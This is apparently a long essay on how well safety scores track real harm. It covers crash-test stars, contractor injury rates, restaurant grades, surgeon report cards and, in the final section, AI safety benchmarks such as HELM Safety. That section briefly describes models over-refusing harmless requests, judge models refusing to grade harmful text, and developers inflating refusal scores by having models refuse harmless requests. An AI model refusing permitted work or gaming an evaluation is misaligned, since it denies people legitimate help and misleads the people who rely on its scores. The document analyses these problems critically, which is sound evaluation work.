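CISA was able to drop score-based deadlines partly because it had records of attacks to compare the scores with. Car crash ratings have been checked against records of real crashes since the early 1990s and have mostly passed. Companies that hire building contractors rely on a safety score that has done much worse, even though it counts actual injuries rather than using crash-test dummy readings.

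### From dummy readings to stars

NHTSA began its 35 mph barrier tests in 1978. Sensors in the dummies record chest acceleration, the load on each thigh bone, and the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which measures the cumulative force on the head. The federal safety standard at the time, which used a 30 mph crash, allowed an HIC of up to 1,000 and a chest acceleration of up to 60 g, or 60 times the acceleration of gravity.

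Few car buyers know what to make of an HIC of 800. Starting with model year 1994, NHTSA switched to a star rating, which *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) describes as a simplified format built on injury probability functions. These are curves that convert a dummy reading into a chance of injury, and researchers had fitted them to laboratory experiments, including some on human cadavers. For severe injuries to the head and chest, the original curves were:

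P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

NHTSA then calculated the chance of at least one of the two injuries, treating them as independent. A chance of 10% or less earned five stars, up to 20% earned four, up to 35% three and up to 45% two. An HIC of 1,000 meant an 18% chance of a severe head injury, and a chest reading of 60 g meant a 20% chance of a severe chest injury. The combined chance was 34%, so a car with both readings got three stars. With an HIC of 500 and a chest reading of 40 g, the combined chance was 9% and the car got five. NHTSA has since changed the dummies and the injury measures, and it now compares each car with the fleet average, but it still converts readings into injury risks and those risks into stars.

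Euro NCAP, which published its first results in 1997, used points instead. A car could earn up to 16 points in the frontal test and 18 in the side test, and the boundaries between star levels were at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) says the points were meant to show how far a car had adopted the best available safety design, not to predict injuries in real crashes.

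American buyers see the stars on a new car's window sticker, and a fleet manager can ask for "five stars" in a tender without understanding the crash measurements behind them, such as chest acceleration. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* claims that the programme's newer truck ratings influence what fleets buy, though Euro NCAP has an interest in saying so.

### What happened in real crashes

Comparing the death rates of cars with different ratings isn't enough to test the ratings, because different people drive the cars. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane 1994), an NHTSA report, gives an example from the late 1980s, when about 520 people died each year per million registered Chevrolet Corvettes, compared with 60 for the Volvo 740 and 760. A Corvette is unlikely to protect people nine times worse than a Volvo, so the more likely explanation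 is that Corvettes attract drivers who crash more often.

Kahane avoided this problem by studying only head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore seat belts and at least one died. Because both cars are in the same crash, it hardly matters which driver was speeding beforehand. He found 396 such collisions between cars that NHTSA had tested or that closely matched a tested model. He used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect in each group of cars.

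In 125 of the collisions, one car had a chest reading of 56 g or less in the crash test and the other had a higher one. Among drivers of the cars with lower readings, 74 died, against 77.6 expected. In the other cars 80 died, against 68.2 expected. The reduction in risk was therefore:

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%

Kahane reports this as statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The 56 g boundary gave the largest reduction of any that produced a sample of about this size. A rough calculation from the counts alone gives a 95% interval from 37% lower risk to 4% higher. Every other way of dividing the cars also favoured those with better test results, by 14% to 26%, which is more reassuring, although these comparisons reused many of the same crashes.

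The largest difference, 26%, came from a single score that combined the head, chest and leg readings. Kahane had chosen its weights to fit these same deaths, but an unweighted sum worked almost as well, which is consistent with Dawes's findings on equal weights. Kahane also found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good results and cars with average ones, so the test was mainly useful for identifying bad cars.

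*Highway Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, also found a significant relationship between predicted injuries and fatality rates. But it questioned whether repeated tests of the same car would give consistent results, and warned that unreliable data could mislead car buyers. It noted that the results applied only to frontal collisions.

Lie and Tingvall similarly checked Euro NCAP's stars against Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from 1994 to early 2000. For each star level, they divided the number of injured drivers in the rated cars by the number in the other cars. In 59 crashes involving a four-star car and at least one serious or fatal injury, 31 drivers of the four-star cars were seriously injured or killed, compared with 48 drivers of the other cars, a ratio of 0.65. For two-star cars, the ratio was 0.92. After adjusting for weight, Lie and Tingvall estimated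 that the risk of serious or fatal injury fell by about 12% per star. They found no clear benefit for minor injuries.

Fifty-nine crashes is a small sample. The counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89 for the four-star ratio, much wider than the article's standard deviation of 0.03 suggests. Later Swedish research had more data and could include five-star cars. Five-star cars had a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars (plus or minus 8 percentage points) and a 68% lower risk of death (plus or minus 32 points). A more recent analysis of about 202,000 two-car crashes found reductions of 22% for serious or fatal injury (plus or minus 4 points) and 40% for death (plus or minus 16 points).

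One European analysis found no significant relationship between Euro NCAP scores and deaths or severe injuries, but its estimates were very imprecise. One odds ratio was 0.6 with an interval from 0.2 to 1.7, so the study could easily have missed a difference of the size found in Sweden.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, runs its own crash tests and rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026), a preprint by three IIHS researchers, estimates that better results in these tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The researchers compared death rates in cars rated good with those in all other rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had never risen. Among people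 wearing seat belts, the death rate was 47% lower in cars rated good in the side test and 19% lower in cars rated good in the oldest frontal test.

These estimates are the newest of the American ones but probably the weakest. Schumacher and colleagues used deaths per registered vehicle without controlling for the driver's age and sex or the car's weight, which brings back the problem of the Corvette and the Volvo. The IIHS was also evaluating its own programme. The researchers acknowledge the missing controls and point out that most of their estimates are close to those of earlier studies that included them.

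Those earlier results vary with the type of crash. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, found a clear trend in favour of better-rated vehicles, but not in every vehicle group. In head-on crashes between vehicles of the same type, the driver of the one rated good had 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of the one rated poor, with an interval from 28% to 91%. For all crashes between such vehicles, the odds were 34% lower, but the interval included no effect. In 2012 the IIHS added a harder test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, controlled for age, sex and weight and found that drivers of cars rated good in this test were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars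 rated poor. For cars rated acceptable, the reduction was 11%.

### What the stars leave out

All these results are averages over many models. Kahane warned that a car with a poor score might still have a lower fatality risk than one with a better score, and Lie and Tingvall said the same about Euro NCAP. A buyer who chooses the car with more stars is more likely to get the safer car, but not certain to.

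A car's weight can affect injury risk more than its star rating does. Lie and Tingvall found that injury risk rose by about 7% for every 100 kg a car weighed below the average, so a car 500 kg lighter than average had about 40% more risk. On their fitted line, the relative risk was 0.90 for a two-star car and 0.66 for a four-star car. A four-star car 500 kg lighter than average would therefore have a relative risk of about 0.93, slightly worse than a two-star car of average weight. NHTSA's weight limit on comparing frontal stars is sensible, but shoppers can easily miss it. The limit may also matter more now, since Euro NCAP has noticed that the cars it tests are getting heavier.

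Star ratings also go out of date. When Lie and Tingvall finished collecting data, no car had yet earned five stars from Euro NCAP. The programme has tightened its criteria repeatedly since then, and *The safest cars on the market*, from the British motoring organisation RAC, warns that a car with five stars in 2020 might not have earned them in 2025. A used-car buyer comparing two five-star cars of different ages may be comparing results from quite different tests.

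Euro NCAP changed the test again in 2026, and researchers will need several years of crash data to check whether the new stars predict injuries. The first Swedish study tested a rating that covered only how well a car protected the people in its front seats. Under the worst score principle, a car could now lose a star for poor automatic braking even if it protects its occupants very well in a crash. CAR magazine's *These are the five safest cars tested by Euro NCAP in 2024* (2025) reported Euro NCAP's promise that five stars would remain "a valid and trusted indicator" of a new car's safety. The new stars may be a better guide to safety overall, but the old evidence doesn't establish that.

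### One number for a contractor

A client that wants a pipeline or a factory can't crash-test the firms that offer to build it. Many clients instead ask for a firm's total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

One hundred full-time workers put in about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers who have a recordable injury in a year. Under US record-keeping rules, an injury or illness is recordable if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid or leads to loss of consciousness, time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job.

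Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues say in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021) that no other safety metric is as widely used as the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). Clients use it to decide which contractors may bid, companies use it to judge managers, and it can affect insurance premiums. *Is the obsession with recordable injury rates a deadly safety distraction?*, an article in the American construction publication ENR, credits the formula with a "beguiling simplicity". The rate has several of the features that help a score spread: it puts all firms on one scale, is easy to calculate and fits into a simple rule such as "no bids from firms above 1.0". It lacks an independent issuer, because contractors count their own injuries.

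The rate ignores severity. A cut that needs four stitches counts as much as a death, and a falling beam that narrowly misses someone doesn't count at all. The rate would also be a poor guide for small firms even if all injuries were equally serious, because small firms have too few injuries. The injury counts in the table follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, on the assumption that every hour of work carries the same small risk of injury and that injuries are independent.

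| Who and for how long | Injuries | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, one year | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 100 workers, one year | 2 | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 100 workers, one year | 10 | 10.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 workers, three years | 6 | 2.0 | 0.73 to 4.4 |
| 5,000 workers, one year | 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 500,000 workers, one year | 10,000 | 2.0 | 1.96 to 2.04 |

A client can't tell from the first two rows which firm is safer. The firm with no injuries could have a long-run rate of 3, and the firm with two could have one of 0.5. Averaging over three years narrows the interval, but it's still wide enough to include both a very good firm and a bad one.

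The noise also affects which firms pass a cut-off. Suppose a client accepts only firms with a rate of 1.0 or less in the past year. A 100-worker firm whose true rate is 1.0 has a 26% chance of failing through bad luck, while one twice as dangerous has a 41% chance of passing. If the client instead picks whichever of the two reports fewer injuries, it will pick the more dangerous firm 18% of the time, and the firms will tie 21% of the time.

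### The evidence against the rate

Hallowell and colleagues worked with senior leaders of ten construction companies, who gave them access to the companies' injury data. For a company with one injury in 200,000 hours, they calculate an interval from 0.18 to 5.66, using a slightly different approximation from the one in the table. They also calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work for 150,000 people, to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place. Companies often report the rate to two decimal places.

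These calculations show only that a firm's rate is imprecise. The researchers also examined the data and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and that the rate has no discernible association with fatalities. If that is right, hiring the firm with the lowest rate does little to prevent deaths on a client's site.

The article's figure of 3.26 trillion hours of work is probably a slip for 3.26 billion. The report version, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), says that the data span 17 years. If all those trillions of hours came from the ten companies, each would have employed nearly ten million full-time workers throughout. Billions would mean a more believable 10,000 or so workers per company. Even that would be a large data set, and the statistical argument about small firms doesn't depend on the data set's exact size.

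Showing that a rate is unrelated to deaths is also harder than showing that it is noisy, because deaths are rare. In American construction, roughly 10 in every 100,000 full-time workers die on the job each year. At that rate, a firm with 100 workers would average one death per century. Researchers can pool firms and years, but they could still miss a weak relationship. Even if the rate is "almost entirely random," contractors may differ in safety in ways that it is too noisy to reveal.

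National trends are consistent with the study, however. ENR reported that construction's recordable injury rate had fallen over a decade without a corresponding fall in the fatality rate. This could mean that precautions against cuts and sprains do little to prevent deaths. Firms may also have become better at keeping injuries off the record, since a low rate helps them win contracts.

### What defenders can say

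The last rows of the table are the best defence of the rate. For an industry with 500,000 workers, random error is tiny, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would be a real change in recorded injuries. The same is true of larger changes at very big companies. The rate can also identify extreme cases, such as a 100-worker firm with ten injuries in a year. Its underlying rate is almost certainly worse than 2.0, and a client would be right to ask why. Hallowell and colleagues say that comparing companies by the rate is invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. That is convincing for the small differences that usually decide a bid, but too strong for extreme cases like this one.

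Defenders also point to the lack of an agreed replacement. Construction Management's *Have we been measuring safety all wrong?* quotes the view that no other measure is as standardised, and that any successor would need to be consistent enough for clients to compare firms fairly. This is a better argument for keeping records than for excluding bidders, because a common scale helps clients only if differences in score reflect differences in safety.

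Some of the industry is looking for alternatives to the injury rate. The INGAA Foundation (2024), which represents companies that build and supply American gas pipelines, has urged the construction industry to adopt leading indicators, meaning measures of precautions taken before anyone gets hurt. Its guide includes the case against the rate as a reprinted appendix, and an August 2024 addition describes a method called high-energy control assessment. An observer lists the hazards on a site that could kill someone, such as a suspended load or an open trench, and records how many have a control that would work even if a worker made a mistake. An observer can collect dozens of these results in a week, so small numbers are less of a problem. But the method needs its own evidence that sites with better results have fewer deaths, and two observers may disagree about what counts as a control.

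The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is still common enough that safety professionals argue about it. In *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance*, a March 2026 podcast episode from the American Society of Safety Professionals, a researcher explained why such metrics are incomplete and recommended a balanced set of measures.

### Why the stars do better

The injury rate can't distinguish a safe year from a lucky one, although it seems the more valid of the two scores because it counts people who were actually hurt. A crash test produces detailed readings from a single crash without waiting for an accident, and even small differences between those readings can be informative.

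Crash test readings are informative because engineers understand how a crash injures people. A car whose side collapses inwards leaves less room for the driver to survive. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, an IIHS study, reports that 10 cm less intrusion by the pillar behind the front door was associated with a 30% lower risk of driver death. There is no similar account of how a sprained ankle on one building site makes a fatal fall on another more likely, and the two can have quite different causes.

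Crash tests also hold most other things constant. Every car of a given type faces the same barrier at the same speed, with the same dummies. A contractor's injury rate depends partly on the work it did that year, how carefully it kept records and whether doctors treated injuries with prescription medicine or only bandages. A roofing firm could have a higher rate than a painting firm and still take better precautions.

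Finally, there are enough serious car crashes to check the ratings against. NHTSA has records of every fatal head-on collision in the United States since 1975, and researchers can group hundreds of crashes by the ratings of the cars involved. The IIHS has used crash data to correct its tests as well as defend them. It studied crashes that still killed people in cars rated good, and used what it learned to design the harder frontal test. Few clients have enough deaths on their sites to learn much from their own records, but they could pool their contractors' records and do something similar.

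People adopted both scores before this evidence existed, so it doesn't explain why they adopted them. NHTSA had been publishing crash results for well over a decade before Kahane could test them properly, because too few people wore seat belts in the early years to provide enough comparable crashes. He did the study because Congress ordered NHTSA in its 1992 budget to find out whether the tests predicted real injuries and deaths. Clients had been using the injury rate for nearly 50 years when Hallowell and colleagues published their analysis, and no law had required clients to check it.

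## Whether publishing grades makes people safer: restaurants, surgeons and car makers

Crash-test stars show which cars protect their drivers better, but they don't prove that publishing the stars saved anyone, because makers might have improved their cars anyway. To measure the effect of publication, researchers have to compare suppliers before and after their grades are published, preferably alongside similar suppliers without published grades. They also have to count harms, because grades can rise while harms stay the same.

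### Los Angeles puts grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but restaurants hadn't posted the results. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and a restaurant below 70 got a card with its numerical score.

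Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, treated the sudden change as a natural experiment. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide when to require posting, so for part of 1998 some restaurants had to show their cards while others could choose whether to.

The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 in late 1998, but most of the increase came from changes to the scoring. In July 1997 the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection, which added about 8 points, and a revision in March 1998 added another 2. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.25 to voluntary ones.

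Tax records showed that customers noticed the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B gained 0.7% and those with a C lost about 1%.

The higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Before the cards, the scores had a smooth distribution, but afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have missed an A by a point or two. But restaurants also lost 19% fewer points for building faults such as poor ventilation, which inspectors can't easily overlook because a colleague may find them at the next visit.

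Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether people were safer. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9% in Los Angeles, so there was no general decline in such illnesses. Using a statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced food-related admissions by 20%.

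That figure was the main reason Fung and colleagues held up restaurant grades as a model of targeted transparency. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about whether to adopt grades and found that officials or commentators had cited the figure in 61% of them. Nobody had re-examined the illness result for nearly 15 years.

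### What the reanalysis changed

Ho and colleagues had believed the result. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied too much for them to detect even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they reproduced the original result, then changed the period, the comparison area, the statistical model and the list of illnesses.

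The original data began in 1995, but longer records showed that Southern California had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases were already falling before any restaurant posted a grade card. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

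| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so the rest of the state was a poor comparison for Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues showed this with a placebo test. They ran the original model as though the other Southern California counties had introduced the cards, although none of them had changed its grading policy. The model estimated a reduction of about 24% from compulsory posting in those counties, compared with 27% in Los Angeles in the same data.

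The model also lacked a term that Jin and Leslie needed to compare the change in food-related admissions with the change in other digestive admissions, in Los Angeles and elsewhere. The changes after January 1998, with the rest of Southern California as the comparison, were as follows, in logarithms (−0.19 is a fall of about 17%).

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
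| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect of the cards is the first difference minus the second, or about 0.01 (0.02 before rounding), which is practically zero. The original model assumed that both kinds of illness changed by the same amount in the comparison area, −0.05, which was the average of their actual changes. As a result, food-related admissions seemed to have fallen much further in Los Angeles than elsewhere, and other digestive admissions seemed to have risen much more. The model then estimated an effect of −0.28, a reduction of about 24%.

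Finally, Jin and Leslie left out campylobacter, which causes about as many confirmed illnesses as salmonella in the United States. When Ho and colleagues included it and added the missing term, the effect was no longer statistically significant, even with the rest of California as the comparison area. But when only the missing term is added, and the original illnesses, period and comparison area are kept, the model still gives a reduction of about 18% for compulsory cards. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the rest of California is a fair comparison.

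Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal. They confirmed that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have had benefits beyond the county's borders.

That is hard to believe for an area of more than 55,000 square miles. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, add that inspectors needed months to visit the county's more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared gradually and in Los Angeles first. In the model, however, the full effect appears across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho also extended the data back two years to include the peak of the outbreak, and found that Los Angeles and the rest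 of California were on different trends before the cards. They say Jin and Leslie now accept that results with the missing term are more trustworthy.

The outbreak is the better explanation, but the reanalysis doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on health. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year by Jin and Leslie's definition. With Southern California as the comparison, the 95% interval for the corrected estimate for compulsory cards runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version that sounder designs can't detect even substantial effects with these data. They didn't re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, which still stand.

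### Grades that depend on the inspector

Grades may not make kitchens cleaner everywhere. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Nearly all restaurants in San Diego had an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose. In New York, inspectors scored inconsistently, and a good score didn't meaningfully predict a clean kitchen later. Ho found no discernible reduction in food poisoning there after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, although he had only a short period to examine. Inspectors there were also spending more time resolving disputes about grades and less on the restaurants with the worst hazards.

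Some of the inconsistency comes from the inspector's schedule rather than the restaurant. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research that found inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, the fifth restaurant of the day would get about 12% fewer citations than the first if their kitchens were in the same condition.

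Restaurants can also clean up temporarily. In 1998, Los Angeles let an owner request one extra inspection a year for $161, so a restaurant with a B could prepare for a second visit. Ho recommends inspecting at unpredictable times instead, which costs a city little and makes it harder to pass with a one-day clean-up.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft study of New York, found that restaurants complied better with food safety rules after grading began, though their sales hardly changed. In the Yelp study by Dai and Luca, posting the scores reduced signs of interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. The alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. These results suggest that diners and restaurants respond to grades, but they don't show that fewer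 people fell ill.

Cities can also defend grades without claiming any effect on health. The National League of Cities' *Making Health Policy Consumer Friendly with Restaurant Grading* (2019) defends them partly on the grounds of better hygiene and partly on the public's right to know. The right to know would justify publishing what inspectors found, but it is a weaker argument for reducing those findings to a letter that depends on who inspected the kitchen.

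### Surgeons who can choose their patients

Leslie himself warned against assuming that the lesson from restaurants would apply to medicine. In 2005 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that health insurers might try to get the best grade even if its criteria weren't right for them. By then, New York and Pennsylvania had been publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon, for more than a decade.

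Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. A formula predicted each patient's risk of death from recorded facts such as age and previous heart attacks, and the state compared a surgeon's actual deaths with the predicted number. This protects surgeons who accept sick patients as long as the formula captures how sick they are, but a surgeon can see things that aren't recorded, such as frailty.

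Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying in surgery, and the formula predicts this correctly. It predicts 6% for the other ten, but the surgeon can see that their risk is really 16%. Without surgery, 30% of these ten would die. The state's average death rate is 3%, and the surgeon's published rate is that average multiplied by actual deaths divided by predicted deaths.

| | Operates on all 100 | Turns the ten away |
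|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in surgery | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Deaths the formula predicts | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Published death rate | 4.25% | 3.0% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Turning the ten patients away lowers the surgeon's death rate from well above the state average to exactly average, even though the surgeon operates no better and more patients die. A study that counts only deaths in surgery would record this as an improvement.

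In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was studied. Using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, they compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with states that did not. After publication, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients went more often to hospitals suited to treating them. On balance, however, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

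Doctors' accounts are consistent with surgeons avoiding the sickest patients. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for their most severely ill patients, and 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on such patients.

Other researchers found benefits. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery had fallen by 41% in three years, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The selection of patients for surgery could explain part of that fall. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that unadjusted deaths among elderly bypass patients had fallen by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and they saw no sign that New Yorkers were increasingly leaving the state for surgery. Their study is better evidence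 of improvement, although it still leaves out patients who never had an operation.

David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum (2004) found that hospitals which New York identified as having high death rates lost about 10% of their bypass patients over the following year and then improved. Jonathan Kolstad (2013) studied surgeons in Pennsylvania and estimated that learning how they compared with their colleagues improved their performance about four times as much as the financial incentive to attract patients. If he is right, a state could get much of the benefit by showing surgeons their results privately, which would give them less reason to avoid sick patients.

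In 2006 New York also began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, from its public results for angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries. James McCabe and colleagues found that doctors treated more of these patients after the change, and that fewer of them died. But a state can only exclude or adjust for conditions it can define and record.

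### Cars that were stronger on one side

Car makers can't turn away the passengers most likely to be hurt, but they can concentrate on the part of the car that the tester hits. When the insurer-funded IIHS introduced its small overlap test in 2012, it crashed only the driver's side into the barrier. By 2016, car makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

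The IIHS next ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that were all rated good for the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger side too. Three of the others would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver's side. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

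This was a mild form of gaming. Drivers were better protected than before, and the IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. The passenger side did not necessarily become any weaker. But a buyer who saw a good rating would have had no reason to suspect that it covered only the driver's seat.

In 2017 the IIHS began rating the passenger side too, and from 2018 a car needed at least an acceptable rating there to earn the institute's highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good passenger-side rating. The earlier test used SUVs, so the two results aren't a true before-and-after comparison, but the RAV4 earned a good rating on both sides after Toyota redesigned it for 2019. Researchers would still need data on passenger deaths to confirm the benefit, as they used data on driver deaths to confirm it for the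 original test.

### Cheap tricks and changeable tests

How much a published grade helps seems to depend on how easily a supplier can raise it without improving safety, and on whether the scorer can respond.

| Case | Way to raise the grade without equal safety | Cost to the supplier | What the scorer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | Turn away patients who are sicker than the formula predicts | A lost fee | The formula and the exclusions, but only for recorded conditions |
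| Restaurants | Benefit from a lenient inspector, or clean up for one visit | Little or nothing | Timing and scoring rules, but not easily the inspector's leniency |
| Cars | Strengthen only the side that hits the barrier | An expensive redesign | The side, speed and barrier |

A surgeon can quickly improve a published death rate by declining a high-risk patient, much as an AI developer can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse harmless requests. A car maker has to build a stronger car even to pass a narrow test. The IIHS could also detect cars strengthened on only one side by crash-testing the other, whereas a state health department may never find out that a surgeon turned someone away.

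Of the three examples, the surgical report cards give the strongest support for the view that a score can mislead and harm people. That support is only moderate, because the studies of surgery patients and of hospitals found improvements. Short-run harm in two states also doesn't show that better adjustment or private reporting would fail.

The crash test supports the view that a rough common score is better than none. The support is fairly strong for drivers, since many makers redesigned their cars in response to the test and drivers of better-rated cars were less likely to die. But it depends on the IIHS's willingness to test the passenger side as well, which its first rating missed. Otherwise, the rating would have continued to give passengers false reassurance.

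Restaurant grades give some support to the view that scores spread because they are easy to use. Cities cited evidence of better health, so they had some concern for accuracy, but they relied on one study for more than a decade and adopted a letter that anyone could read from the pavement. Grades probably made some kitchens cleaner, which supports the case for rough scores. It is still unknown whether they prevented food poisoning. A city could test this better by introducing grades in randomly chosen districts first and counting laboratory-confirmed illnesses as well as hospital admissions.

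## How AI safety scores are built and why they are easy to adopt

Buyers can compare the safety of AI models using several free scores. HELM Safety averages five tests into one number, and AILuminate grades models relative to other models. In the AI Safety Index, experts give letter grades to whole companies. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker lists the results of 17 tests without combining them. The makers of all four faced the same choices about indicators, weights and cut-offs as the makers of car and hospital ratings, and some of those choices matter more than the small differences in scores that readers notice.

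### Five tests and one average

Before *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), developers mostly chose which safety tests to report, which made models hard to compare. *HELM Safety* cited a survey of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models. The Stanford University group ran five existing tests on 24 models from nine developers.

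BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim probably planted a bomb when the text doesn't say. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests for dangerous help. HarmBench has 321 harmful requests, including one for an email that persuades a named person to click on a link, and AnthropicRedTeam uses attacks that people wrote to provoke bad answers. XSTest also checks for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

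HELM Safety's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the unweighted average of five test results. A computer can mark one of the tests, BBQ, by comparing each answer with the correct one. For the other four, two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, judge each response, and HELM Safety averages their scores.

The choice of judges was limited because some models refuse to grade harmful text. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of one weak model's HarmBench responses, it successfully graded only 73% of them. Such gaps could badly distort a score. If 30 of 100 responses are harmful and the judge skips 27 of those, 70 of the 73 graded responses are harmless, so the model scores 96% instead of 70%. GPT-4o and Llama didn't refuse, which is a good reason to use them, but both were also among the 24 ranked models, so each helped to grade itself.

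The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results for six companies' models in November 2025.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | DeepSeek | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
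| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| HELM Safety score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

xAI's 0.84 looks respectable, but its model did badly on well over half of HarmBench. The other four tests hide this because nearly every model does well on them. A model that scored zero on HarmBench and 0.97 on the rest would still get 0.78 overall. The five tests have equal weights, yet HarmBench accounts for about 80% of the gap between OpenAI and xAI, much as reputation dominated the hospital rankings that Pope studied.

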